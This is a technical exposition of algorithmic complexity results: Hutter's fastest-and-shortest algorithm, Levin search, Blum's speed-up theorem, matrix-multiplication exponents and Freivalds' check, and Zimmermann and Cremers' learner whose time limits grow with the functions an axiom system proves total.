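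AIXItl is not bounded-optimal, because it needs about 2^l times as many steps as the policies it competes with. Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In the average-case version, a program qualifies if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. They would accept such a program "unless k were enormous". For AIXItl, k would be about 2^l even without counting the setup. Their example computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. To compete with all of them, AIXItl would need a machine faster by about that factor, a number with 20 million digits. Even then, it would be ahead only in claimed reward, whereas Russell and Subramanian compare actual results.

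Russell and Subramanian's standard does not provide a way to find the best program, although one always exists because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. They construct such programs for simple agents that run a fixed sequence of decision procedures, in environments that reset after each decision. They also need to know the probabilities of the environments or learn from samples, while Hutter uses the universal mixture for any environment.

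One could combine the two approaches by looking for the program within l bits and t steps per cycle that has the highest expected reward under ξ. This program would be the ideal policy under Hutter's limits, and once it was found, each cycle would take at most t steps. But finding it would require comparing expected rewards that no program can compute exactly. AIXItl uses provable lower bounds instead. It also never selects one policy permanently, so it has to run all the remaining ones again in every cycle.

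## Hutter's fastest and shortest algorithm for well-defined problems

AIXItl runs every remaining policy again in every cycle, which multiplies its computing time by 2^l. In 2000, the year he described AIXItl, Hutter also developed an algorithm that avoids such a factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) shows how to turn any program p* into a new program, M_p*, that computes the same function. On large enough inputs, M_p* usually takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably computes that function. However, M_p* also has a fixed additional running time, which is too long for any computer to complete.

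### Levin search

M_p* builds on Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search solves inversion problems, where the task is to find some y with g(y) = x, given a value x and a function g that is quick to compute. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers greater than 1. If x is 8,051, a solution y is the pair 83 and 97.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length l(p) a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the time. Whenever a program prints an answer, Levin search computes g of that answer and compares the result with x. It stops at the first answer that passes. If some program p finds a solution, the search takes at most

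2^(l(p)) · time⁺(p, x) steps,

where time⁺(p, x) is the time that p takes on x plus the time for checking its answer. If a 20-bit program could factor a number in one second, Levin search would need up to 12 days. For a 40-bit program it would need up to 35,000 years. But the factor 2^(l(p)) is the same for every x, so the running time of Levin search grows no faster with the size of the problem than that of the best program, even if nobody knows what the best program is.

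An ordinary computer has to alternate between the programs because it can run only one at a time. In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) describes a version that works in phases, with a step limit t that starts at 2 and doubles each time. Each phase starts over and runs every program p of length l(p) ≤ log₂ t bits for t · 2^(−l(p)) steps. One phase takes at most t steps, and all phases together take less than twice as long as the last one. Since the last phase may also be almost twice as long as necessary, alternating between programs increases the running time by at most a further factor of 4.

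Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proposed an even simpler schedule. It gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on, so program k gets one step in every 2^k. Hutter points out that this schedule is worse than Levin's only by a constant factor, even for programs far down the list, because Levin search is itself a program on the list. But the constant is large, and Hutter recommends Levin's schedule in practice.

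Levin search has to check every answer because an arbitrary program can print anything. If computing g takes an hour, the search spends an hour checking every wrong answer. Many problems also have no separate check. For example, there is generally no quick way to tell whether a proposed value for a distant digit of π, or a proposed action for a learning agent, is right.

The other limitation is the factor 2^(l(p)). Chedid recalls that Solomonoff argued in 1985 that a machine should not start from nothing with every new problem, and proposed reducing this factor by building programs from references to earlier solutions. If three 8-bit references can replace a 60-bit program, the length falls to 24 bits and the search becomes 2^36, or about 70 billion, times faster.

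### The theorem

Hutter replaces the check of each answer with a proof about the program. If p provably computes the same function as p*, all of its answers are correct and need no further check. The theorem states that

time of M_p* on x ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_t_p(x) + c_p.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the input.
- p is any program for which the axiom system contains a proof that p and p* give the same output on every input.
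- t_p(x) is an upper limit on the number of steps that p takes on x. A program computes this limit, and the axiom system must also contain a proof that it is never too low.
- time_t_p(x) is the number of steps needed to compute t_p(x).
- d_p and c_p are constants that depend on p, its time bound and the proof, but not on x.

The inequality holds for every such p at once, and nobody needs to know p, its time bound or the proof in advance. Suppose p* sorts n names by trying every possible order until one is alphabetical, which takes on the order of n! attempts. Merge sort needs only about n log n comparisons, and textbooks prove both that it sorts correctly and that it is this fast. M_p*, though built from the slow p*, therefore also sorts in on the order of n log n steps once n is large enough for the constants not to matter.

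A problem is well-defined here if someone can state it in the formal language of the axiom system. M_p* can start from a precise specification of the function and does not need a program for it. Hutter says the theorem does not help with vaguely specified problems.

### How M_p* works

M_p* runs three processes in parallel:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof ends with the statement that some p computes the same function as p* and never takes more than t_p steps, A adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.
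- Process B gets 10% of the time. For each pair on the list, it computes the value of t_p(x) for the actual input x. It computes all these values in parallel, as in Levin search, and gives each pair a fraction 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) of its time. It keeps a record of the program with the lowest value so far.
- Process C gets 80% of the time. It runs the program that currently holds the record, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting from the beginning each time. If the program finishes within the period, C prints its output and everything stops.

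Before B has computed any bound, C runs p*. On inputs of ordinary size, p* finishes long before A finds a useful proof. In that case, M_p* runs p* in bursts and takes up to about 4 times as long as p* alone.

Separating B from C removes Levin's large factor from the main part of the running time. M_p* runs only the time bounds in parallel, because running all the programs on the list that way would give each only a small fraction of the time. The bounds are often much quicker to compute than the answers, since a bound such as 2n³ depends only on the size of the input. Almost all the remaining time goes to a single program.

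This is also why the theorem refers to t_p(x) rather than p's actual running time. If the only provable bound for a fast program is a thousand times too high, B may select a slower program with a tighter bound.

### Where the constants come from

Writing l(proof) for the length of the proof about p, we can follow the time that each process needs.

There are fewer than 2^(l(proof)+1) strings of at most that length, and checking whether one of them is a valid proof takes on the order of l(proof)² steps. A gets a tenth of the time, so p is on the list after at most

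T_A = 10 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · l(proof)² steps, up to a constant factor.

B may have to wait for this. It then gives the bound t_p a fraction 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) of its own tenth, so it has computed t_p(x) after at most

T_B = T_A + 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_t_p(x) steps.

At that moment, C is in a period of k steps. Its earlier periods add up to almost k steps, and C gets 80% of the time, so k is at most about 0.8 · T_B. If C finishes in this period or the next, it has used at most 4k steps, and the total time is at most 4k / 0.8, or 4 · T_B. If both periods are too short, C keeps doubling the period length until it exceeds the best bound. Hutter shows that the total time is then at most 5 · t_p(x).

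The sum of the two cases, 4 · T_B + 5 · t_p(x), is an upper limit for both. Substituting T_B gives the constants in the theorem. The number that multiplies time_t_p(x) is

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)),

and the part that is the same for every x is

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · l(proof)², again up to a constant factor.

To see where the 5 comes from, suppose p needs exactly 1,024 steps, B has computed this number early on, and no better program turns up. A program must finish in fewer steps than the period has, so the period of 1,024 steps is too short. C has used 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 steps by the end of that period, and the next period's 2,048 steps bring the total to 4,095. Since C gets 80% of the time, M_p* has taken about 5,120 steps, or five times 1,024.

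Hutter's calculation counts the last period in full, although p finishes halfway through it. If C stops as soon as p does, it uses only 3,071 steps and the factor is 3.75. Hutter notes that giving C a larger share of the time reduces the factor from 5 to just over 4 but increases d_p and c_p, and that he could not reduce the factor further. If the last period were counted only until p finishes, the same change would reduce the factor to just over 3.

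The other two terms matter far more in practice. If p and its time bound together have 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text, d_p is about 4 × 10^10. For a 200-bit proof, c_p is about 5 × 10^66, up to the constant factor, or about 80 times the setup time of AIXItl for the same proof length. Useful proofs are probably much longer.

On problems that suit both methods, Levin search multiplies the running time of a 20-bit program by about a million. M_p* multiplies it by 5 but adds 5 × 10^66 steps if the proof has 200 bits. M_p* is therefore certain to be faster only if the program itself runs for more than about 5 × 10^60 steps.

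The usual notation for running times omits constants, so it shows none of this. Hutter remarks that 10^42 also counts as a constant and that one could read the paper as a warning about this notation. He suggests that better theorem provers could make the constants smaller. He also speculates that holographic proofs, which a computer can check by reading only a small part of them, could reduce the constants to their logarithms. This seems too optimistic for c_p, because faster checking reduces only the factor l(proof)², while the factor 2^(l(proof)+1) comes from the number of strings that A has to check.

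The calculation also assumes that the universal machine can simulate any program without slowing it down and can interrupt it at any step. If A, B and C have to take turns on one processor, A and B may take up to four times as long, while C does not slow down.

Some programs provably give the right answer but have no known good time bound that is quick to compute. Hutter's examples include exact methods for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). One can always use the running time of p itself as the bound, and compute it by running p and counting the steps. But then time_t_p(x) is about as large as the running time of p, and M_p* is slower than p by a factor of 5 + d_p, which is large, like the factor in Levin search.

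### Blum's speed-up theorem

A general method for finding the fastest program seems to contradict Manuel Blum's 1967 theorem that some problems have no fastest program. For instance, there is a computable function f such that for every program that computes f, another takes at most s steps where the first takes 2^s, on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, so the series of improvements never ends. Hutter adds that the programs in such a series get longer and that no algorithm can generate the series.

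M_p* is also a program, so if p* computes Blum's function f, some program q computes f exponentially faster than M_p* does. Suppose the axiom system could prove that q and p* compute the same function. Then the step count of q would serve as a time bound for q, and M_p* would need at most (5 + d_q) times as many steps as q, plus c_q. On large inputs, this contradicts q being exponentially faster. So no such proof exists, and process A never adds q to its list.

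M_p* therefore comes close only to the fastest program that has a correctness proof, and Blum's theorem shows that Hutter could not have dropped this condition. The programs with proofs may themselves form an endless series of improvements, in which case M_p* is faster than each of them on large enough inputs. This is also consistent, because by a theorem of Gödel's the axiom system cannot prove M_p* correct, so M_p* is not one of these programs.

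How much the condition excludes depends on the problem. Hutter argues that for solving a puzzle or computing the digits of π, people usually invent an algorithm and then prove that it works, often with a time bound. The condition excludes little for such problems. Blum's functions are artificial, and the argument above gives no example of a practical problem whose best program lacks a proof, though such problems may exist.

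### One program that is both fast and short

Hutter's second theorem shows that a program can be nearly as short as possible without losing speed on large inputs. This may be surprising, because a fast program might seem to need more ideas, and therefore more code, than a slow one. Merge sort, for example, takes more lines than sorting by trying every order. To state the theorem, Hutter needs a measure of how complex a function is, and he considers three.

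The Kolmogorov complexity K(p*) of the program's text is unsuitable because it also counts irrelevant details, such as the information in any code that the program never uses.

A more natural measure is

K′(f) = the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) for every x.

No algorithm can compute K′, or even produce guesses that eventually converge to it. A short program may agree with f on a million inputs and run forever on the next, and no algorithm can identify all such cases, even if it can revise its answers.

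Hutter therefore counts only programs with a proof:

K″(p*) = the length of the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*.

An algorithm can approximate K″ from above, as with the Kolmogorov complexity of a string. It goes through all proofs and records the shortest program found so far. K″ is never smaller than K′, and it is larger if the shortest program for the function has no correctness proof.

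By the second theorem, there is a program p̃ that computes the same function as p*, has length at most K″(p*) plus a constant, and satisfies the same time limit as M_p*. To prove this, let p′ be the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*, and let p̃ be M_p′, the accelerated version of p′. The instructions for processes A, B and C have a fixed length, so p̃ is longer than p′ by only a constant. The constants d_p and c_p change slightly because the proofs now refer to p′.

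In the sorting example, p̃ consists of the few lines that try every order, plus the code for the three processes. It does not contain merge sort but rediscovers it through the proof search. Hutter concludes that longer programs can save a fixed number of steps but cannot improve the rate at which the running time grows. That fixed number is about as large as c_p, so in practice merge sort is well worth its extra length.

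### Chedid's variation

Chedid tried to get rid of the additive constant by applying Levin search directly to proofs. His algorithm has one loop in place of three parallel processes. It works in phases with budgets of t = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each phase has three parts:

1. For every proof f of at most log₂ t bits, write down the first t · 2^(−l(f)) characters.
2. If these characters end with the statement that some p is equivalent to p* and has the time bound t_p, compute t_p(x) for at most t · 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) steps. Keep the program with the lowest bound.
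3. Run that program for at most t steps. If it finishes, print its output and stop. Otherwise, double t.

Chedid gives the running time as at most l(f)² · t_p(x), up to a constant factor, where l(f) is the length of the proof that led to the winning program. This bound would be a remarkable improvement, since it lacks the enormous term c_p.

The derivation, however, assumes that the algorithm stops in a phase whose budget T is no larger than t_p(x), which is often impossible. The algorithm does not finish writing out a proof of l(f) bits until t reaches l(f) · 2^(l(f)). For a 200-bit proof this is about 3 × 10^62, even if x is so small that p would finish in ten steps. The algorithm still has to spend time finding the proof, so the formula is valid only for inputs on which p runs at least as long as the search.

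On inputs that large, Chedid's factor of l(f)², which is 40,000 for a 200-bit proof, is worse than Hutter's factor of 5. The variation also does worse on small inputs, because it runs nothing until it has found a proof, while M_p* starts with p* and usually finishes with it. The variation is simpler to describe and program, but it does not reduce the overhead that makes M_p* impractical.

### Multiplying matrices

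Hutter illustrates the first theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The textbook method computes each of the n² entries of the product with n multiplications and n − 1 additions. That makes n²(2n − 1) operations, so 2n³ is a valid time bound.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the textbook eight. Larger matrices can each be divided into four blocks, and the same method applied recursively. For n × n matrices, the number of operations is about c · n^2.81 for some constant c, where the exponent is log₂ 7 rounded to two decimals.

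If p* is the textbook method, M_p* needs at most 5c · n^2.81 operations plus the two lower-order terms, even though p* does not use Strassen's idea. Computing the time bound takes only about (log n)² steps. For n = 1,000 that is about 100 steps, but if d_p is 4 × 10^10, the second term is still 4 × 10^12, while the textbook method takes 2 × 10^9 operations for the whole product.

When Hutter wrote the paper, nobody knew whether two n × n matrices could be multiplied in only d · n² · log n operations for some constant d. If a method that fast existed and had a proof, M_p* would automatically be as fast, apart from the factor 5 and the smaller terms. Many researchers expected that the exponent of n could come arbitrarily close to 2, the lowest possible value because the product has n² entries.

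OpenAI settled the question on 24 November 2026 with an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the theorem also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. For every n of at least 2, a method that uses only arithmetic operations on the entries needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

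The proof supposes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt all 592 modules of the proof's version for the proof checker Lean and confirmed that version with two checking programs.

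So the method whose existence Hutter left open does not exist. If d is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, n² · log n falls below the limit of n^(9/4)/2 once n exceeds about four million. With a larger d, this happens at a larger n. Hutter counts arithmetic operations on the entries, and the theorem limits the number of those same operations. It does not cover programs that manipulate the individual bits of the entries in some other way.

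OpenAI had published the matching upper limit in October, arguing that a method with exponent 9/4 exists but not constructing one. Within weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave explicit algorithms. For every γ > 0, Pass describes an algorithm that multiplies n × n integer matrices in on the order of n^(9/4+γ) operations. The previous record for the exponent was about 2.3712. Like Strassen, Pass takes a fixed recipe for small matrices and applies it to blocks of larger ones. The recipe multiplies v × v matrices with r multiplications, and Pass chooses v and r to make log_v(r) as close to 9/4 as desired.

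M_p* benefits from this without any change. Each such recipe is a finite list of formulas that can be proved correct by multiplying them out, so its proof has always been among those that process A goes through. With the textbook method as p*, the M_p* that Hutter defined could therefore already multiply integer matrices in the order of n^(9/4+γ) operations for every γ > 0, more than twenty years before anyone knew this was possible. It is also a single program that covers every γ, while Pass's construction requires a different recipe for each γ.

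M_p* has no practical benefit here. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous, and M_p* would add c_p to them. Even with a 200-bit proof, c_p exceeds the textbook method's 2n³ operations until n is about 10^22, and such a matrix has more than 10^44 entries. Anyone using the new algorithm would run it directly, since M_p* can be up to five times slower. Hutter made the same point about Strassen's method. M_p* is of interest only while a faster program may still be undiscovered. For matrix multiplication, such a program can no longer have an exponent below 9/4, but it could still have smaller constants or save a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

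Hutter ended the paper by asking whether searching for the asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. He thought that Levin search, matrix multiplication and M_p* suggested that it will, though perhaps only because nobody had found anything better. The new matrix algorithms are another example.

### Checking a product

Hutter chose matrix multiplication partly because it seemed unsuitable for Levin search. As far as he knew, checking a proposed product took at least c · n^2.81 operations, about as long as computing the product with Strassen's method. Levin search would have to repeat this check for every wrong answer.

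This is true only of checks that never make a mistake. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check that uses random numbers. To test whether C is the product of A and B, we choose a column r of n random bits, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. Each of the three multiplications takes about 2n² operations, so the check takes about 6n².

If C is the correct product, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Whatever the other bits of r are, at most one of the two possible values of bit j makes row i times r equal to zero. The check therefore detects the error with probability at least 1/2. A wrong product passes twenty independent checks with probability less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, these twenty checks take 1.2 × 10^8 operations, about a seventeenth as many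 as the textbook method.

With this check, Levin search can multiply matrices after all. Because it tests many wrong answers, it must repeat the check more times to keep the overall risk of error low, but the number of repetitions grows only logarithmically with the number of answers. Apart from the factor 2^(l(p)), the running time grows almost as slowly as that of the best method. M_p* replaces this factor with 5, and its answer is certain to be correct if the axioms are true. Hutter's general claim that M_p* applies to more problems than Levin search remains correct, but problems whose answers have no quick check, even a randomized one, illustrate it better than matrix multiplication does.

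### Accelerating a predictor or an agent

Predictions are answers of this kind. If a program outputs a probability of 78% for the next bit, no simple test shows whether a given mixture over programs would assign that value. Levin search therefore does not help compute such a mixture quickly, and M_p* is the natural candidate.

M_p* cannot compute the universal mixture ξ, however, because it only speeds up computations that are already possible. We could give it a formal specification of ξ, such as one for ξ(x) to ten decimal places. But no program computes these values, so if the axioms are true, process A never finds a program to add to its list, and process C never prints anything.

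A predictor that uses the time-limited mixture ξ_tl is a suitable p*. It runs up to 2^l environment programs for up to t steps each. Many of these programs may be equivalent, for instance because they differ only in parts that they never use. A faster predictor might recognise groups of equivalent programs and run only one from each group. If there are proofs that this predictor computes the same function as p* and that it satisfies a good time bound, M_p* will be almost as fast as it on long inputs.

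M_p* can also be applied to AIXItl with fixed limits, which is computable. Hutter describes AIXItl as a precursor of M_p* in a special setting. M_p* would replace the factor 2^l, which applies in every cycle, with a larger overhead that arises only once. Suppose AIXItl takes 10^12 steps per cycle, as it does for l = 20 and t = 10^6, and an equivalent program takes 10^7. M_p* would average at most about 5 × 10^7 steps per cycle in the long run. With a 200-bit proof, it would have to act for about 5 × 10^54 cycles before the steps saved made up for c_p. A real proof would be much longer, since it has to contain a definition of AIXItl, the new program and its time bound.

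The theorem does not establish that a much faster program equivalent to AIXItl exists. If every program that makes the same choices as AIXItl needs about 2^l · t steps per cycle, so does M_p*. The faster program must also match AIXItl exactly, including its mistakes and its choices in cycles where a good policy exceeds the time limit, so a better agent that sometimes acts differently does not qualify. AIXItl's choices depend on which policies pass its proof search, so the faster program must either repeat that search or come with a proof of the search's outcome.

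Agents and predictors read their input one percept at a time and produce an output after each. Hutter outlines a version of M_p* for this setting, in which the input x is everything read so far. M_p* stores the inputs and outputs so that process C can start a new program from the beginning and run it on the stored input. M_p* reads a new symbol only when the program has used up the stored ones, and it produces an output only when the program goes beyond what M_p* has already produced. The old and new outputs cannot conflict, because all programs on the list compute the same function.

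Process A does not depend on x, so it continues, and M_p* incurs c_p only once. The values of the time bounds depend on x, which keeps growing, so process B restarts after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps. Restarting after every new symbol could prevent it from ever finishing a long calculation. With these changes, the theorem still holds with a slightly larger d_p.

The limit applies to the total time for everything read so far, not to each cycle. If C switches to a new program after a million cycles, that program must process all million stored percepts before choosing the next action. Once its setup is complete, AIXItl has a fixed time limit for each action, but M_p* does not, so a single action may take longer than many earlier ones together.

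## Zimmermann and Cremers: letting provable time bounds decide what is learned

M_p* can speed up a computable predictor, but it cannot make Solomonoff induction computable. *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* (Zimmermann and Cremers, 2012) applies M_p*'s joint search through programs and proofs to this problem. The paper's predictor compares programs with the observed bits, as Solomonoff induction does, but stops each program at a time limit. The limit rises as an axiom system Σ proves more functions total (defined for every input), so what the predictor can learn depends on what Σ can prove.

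### The objection to fixed limits

Zimmermann and Cremers call a program the generator of a possible world if it prints an infinite stream of bits. No algorithm can decide which programs do this. In their view, a predictor that considers only the programs an algorithm can recognise as generators therefore leaves out others that may be meaningful, while one that considers every generator may be uncomputable.

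Hutter's bounded agent avoids the dilemma by using limits on length and time that somebody has to choose. Zimmermann and Cremers object to introducing "specific resource constraints" directly, and want the limit to follow from what Σ can prove. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers stated the general aim three years later in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* (2015), writing that work on foundations should reduce arbitrary parameters, often called "magic numbers".

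The objection is reasonable for fixed limits. With a limit of t steps per bit, a predictor permanently loses every program whose time per bit grows without bound, however well the program fits the data. For example, a program that needs n² steps for its first n bits takes 2n − 1 steps for the nth bit alone, which eventually exceeds any t. But a limit of 2^n steps after n observations would keep that program, and it requires no proofs. So the case for using Σ has to be that it provides a better growing limit, or a better reason for choosing one.

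### What counts as learning

A learning system Λ takes the bits observed so far and gives a probability for each possible next bit. The two probabilities add up to 1, and both are fractions, so a program can compute them exactly. To predict several bits, Λ adds each predicted bit to its input and multiplies the probabilities. If it gives the next bit a probability of 0.9 and the one after that 0.8, it gives the pair a probability of 0.72.

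A sequence s is *learnable in the limit* by Λ if, for every ε > 0, there is an n₀ such that

Λ gives the next k bits of s a probability above 1 − ε, for every n ≥ n₀ and every k ≥ 1,

where n is the number of bits observed. The condition is demanding because k has no upper limit. A predictor that forever gave the correct next bit a probability of 99% would not satisfy it, since the probability of the next 69 bits together would already be below one half. On the other hand, n₀ can be as large as it likes, and the learner never has to know that it has reached n₀. E. Mark Gold introduced learning in the limit in 1967 for learners that name a definite hypothesis instead of giving probabilities.

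The *generator time function* of a program p is

G_p(n) = the number of steps that the universal machine U takes to print the first n bits of p's output.

If p stops printing before the nth bit, G_p(n) is infinite. The many programs that print the same sequence can have very different generator time functions. A learner can't determine which of them produced its data, but it only needs one that prints the same bits.

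### The guard function

Zimmermann and Cremers require little of Σ. An algorithm must be able to list Σ's theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …. For each computable function f there must be a sentence stating that f is total, and Σ may prove this sentence only if it is true. The learner will compute f, so a false theorem of this kind could make it wait forever.

Let Tot_n(Σ) be the set of functions that the first n theorems declare total. The *guard function* is

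g(n) = the largest value of f(n) among all f in Tot_n(Σ),

or 0 if the set is empty. The set is finite and its members are total, so the learner can always compute g(n). Once the theorem about some f has appeared on the list, g(n) is at least f(n). The guard function therefore dominates every function that Σ ever proves total.

No algorithm can list all total computable functions, but one can list those that Σ proves total, and the learner uses only these. The guard function is total but not on the list. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) explains why for Peano arithmetic, where a function that dominates all provably total functions cannot itself be provably total.

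### One inference step

The Σ-driven learner Λ(Σ) gives every program one of three labels: candidate, suspended or discarded. After the nth bit arrives, it proceeds as follows.

1. Derive the theorem φₙ and compute g(n).
2. Go through all programs of at most n bits, skipping the discarded ones. A program that is new to the list starts as a candidate.
3. Run each program until it has printed n bits or used g(n) steps.
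4. If the program prints its nth bit in time and the bit is correct, label it a candidate. Its weight is 2^(−(ℓ(p) + r)), where ℓ(p) is its length and r is the number of times it has returned from suspension.
5. If the bit is wrong, discard the program for good.
6. If the program runs out of time, suspend it. Its weight is 0 until it returns.
7. Divide the weights of the candidates by their total and use them to predict the next bit. If there are no candidates, give 0 and 1 a probability of ½ each.

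The time limit also applies to the prediction in step 7. If a candidate does not produce the next bit within the limit, the learner treats it as having predicted a 0.

There are at most 2^n programs of at most n bits, and each runs for at most g(n) steps, so the inference step always ends. Zimmermann and Cremers do not work out its running time. The test runs alone can take up to 2^n · g(n) steps, and for a strong Σ, g(n) soon far exceeds 2^n.

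Solomonoff's weights depend only on program length, but under the penalty r, each return from suspension also halves a program's weight, as if the program were one bit longer. In the slides for their talk on the paper, also called *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective*, Zimmermann and Cremers explain that the penalty is needed for what they call the hard case. A program's running time may cross the guard function infinitely often, so that the program alternates between suspension and candidacy forever. Without a penalty, it would return with its full weight each time. Whenever it was about to run out of time again, it would count as predicting a 0, whatever the true next bit was, and the learner's errors might never die out.

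### An example with two programs

Suppose only two programs matter. Program P is 3 bits long and needs n³ steps to print its first n bits. Program Q is 5 bits long and needs 4n steps. Both print the first five observed bits correctly, but P prints 0 as the sixth bit and Q prints 1. Suppose also that the early theorems of Σ establish only that n² is total, and that the fifth establishes that 2n³ is total.

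| Bits observed | Guard g(n) | Steps P needs | Status of P | Status of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | Suspended | Too long to be included |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | Suspended | Too long to be included |
| 5 | 250 | 125 | Candidate, weight 2^(−4) | Candidate, weight 2^(−5) |

After three and four bits there are no candidates, so the learner gives each possible next bit a probability of ½. After the fifth bit, the new theorem raises the guard from 25 to 250 and P returns. It has been suspended once, although the suspension lasted for two steps, so its weight is 2^(−(3+1)) = 1/16. Q has never been suspended, and its weight is 1/32. The probability of P's prediction, a 0, is

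(1/16) / (1/16 + 1/32) = 2/3.

If Σ had proved 2n³ total by the third step, P would have kept its full weight of 1/8, and the probability would be 4/5. If Σ never proved anything beyond n², P would remain suspended and the learner would rely on Q alone. If the sixth bit is then a 0, the learner with the theorem about 2n³ discards Q and assigns P probability 1. Without the theorem, it has no candidates left and returns to a probability of ½, although a 3-bit program explains all six bits.

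### The generator-predictor theorem

Zimmermann and Cremers's main result, the generator-predictor theorem, states a condition under which the learner succeeds:

Λ(Σ) can learn a sequence s if there is a program p that prints s and a function f that dominates G_p and is provably total in Σ.

With Peano arithmetic as Σ, for example, this covers every sequence that some program prints within n², 2^n or a tower of n twos.

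The proof has two steps. The first shows that the learner eventually keeps a good program permanently. Let p and f be as in the theorem. From some step n₁ on, p is short enough to be on the learner's list, the theorem about f has appeared, and f(n) is at least G_p(n). The guard is at least f(n), so p never runs out of time again. Since p also never prints a wrong bit, its number of returns stays the same from then on, and so does its weight, c = 2^(−(ℓ(p) + r)).

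In the second step, the authors argue that the total weight of the programs that fail the condition shrinks to zero. The weights 2^(−ℓ) of all programs add up to at most 1, so the programs beyond some length together weigh less than ε/2. The authors say that each of the finitely many shorter ones that fail the condition is eventually discarded, stays suspended forever, or returns infinitely often and loses half its weight each time. After enough steps, these also weigh less than ε/2 in total. The programs that meet the condition have a total weight of at least c, so their share of the total approaches 1.

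The second step does not account for some programs. The guard function grows faster than any function Σ proves total, so a program can print s and stay within the guard even though no provably total function bounds its running time. Such a program keeps its weight, so Zimmermann and Cremers' claim about the remaining weight is not quite right, though the program does no harm because its predictions are correct. Their argument also deals with one prediction at a time, while the definition of learnability requires a high probability for all future bits together.

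Both gaps close if we count wrong predictions instead of bad programs. After a wrong prediction, the learner either discards the program or suspends it for running out of time, and a suspended program returns with half its previous weight. Over the whole run, a program of length ℓ therefore puts a weight of at most

2^(−ℓ) · (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2 · 2^(−ℓ)

behind wrong predictions, and all programs together put at most 2. From step n₁ on, the candidates have a total weight of at least c. The probabilities that the learner gives to wrong bits after n₁ thus add up to at most 2/c. Since this sum is finite, what remains of it after n steps shrinks to zero as n grows, and so does the probability of any error in the entire future. The same count covers a program that printed a wrong bit while it was suspended. The procedure as worded may readmit it, because it compares only the newest bit with the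 data.

The choice of universal machine matters less here than for AIXI. Zimmermann and Cremers note that it changes running times by at most a logarithmic factor. An axiom system that proves f total can normally also prove f² total, which more than makes up for this factor, so the same sequences meet the theorem's condition whichever machine is used. The machine still affects program lengths and therefore how soon the learner succeeds.

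### Why a bound is enough

The theorem requires a proof in Σ that f is total. The program p must also keep printing forever, and f must dominate p's running time, but Σ need not be able to prove either of these.

Suppose a program checks one possible proof in Σ after another. It prints a 1 for each one that does not prove 0 = 1, and stops if it finds one that does. If Σ is consistent, the program prints ones forever, but if Σ also contains enough arithmetic, it cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Checking the nth proof is quick, though, so the running time stays below n³ from some point on, and Σ easily proves that n³ is total. The learner therefore keeps this program as a candidate even though Σ cannot prove that it prints ones forever.

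A sequence of ones also has simpler programs, and Σ can prove that those never stop. Zimmermann and Cremers say this holds in general. If Σ proves a suitable f total, then some program q prints the same sequence as p, and Σ can prove that q never stops. They leave the proof to a companion manuscript, but we can construct q directly. For each n, q runs p for f(n) steps and prints p's nth bit, or a 0 if p has not produced that bit yet. Because f dominates G_p, p misses this limit for only finitely many n, and q can store the correct bits for those cases. Because Σ proves f total, it can also prove that q always prints another bit.

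AIXItl needs a separate proof about each policy before using it, and M_p* needs one about each faster program. Λ(Σ) needs no theorem about the individual programs it tests, because a single theorem, such as one stating that 2^n is total, lets it use every program whose running time stays below 2^n.

### A ladder of axiom systems

Some computable functions grow too fast for a given Σ to prove them total. Zimmermann and Cremers use reverse mathematics to show where these limits lie for well-known axiom systems. Researchers in this field, which Harvey Friedman founded in the 1970s, determine which axioms a theorem requires. Many theorems of ordinary mathematics are equivalent to one of five standard systems of increasing strength: RCA₀, WKL₀, ACA₀, ATR₀ and Π¹₁-CA₀.

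The weakest of them, RCA₀, has the axioms of Peano arithmetic but allows proof by induction only for simple statements, as *Reverse Mathematics and Recursive Graph Theory* explains. It also has an axiom stating, roughly, that a set of numbers exists if an algorithm can decide which numbers belong to it. The functions that RCA₀ proves total are exactly the *primitive recursive* functions. A program can compute such a function using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start.

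Primitive recursive functions can grow very fast. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) measures their growth with a hierarchy that starts with f₀(n) = n + 1. Each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from n. So f₁(n) = 2n, f₂(n) = n · 2^n, and f₃(3) already has about 121 million digits. Every primitive recursive function stays below one of these functions on all inputs of at least 2.

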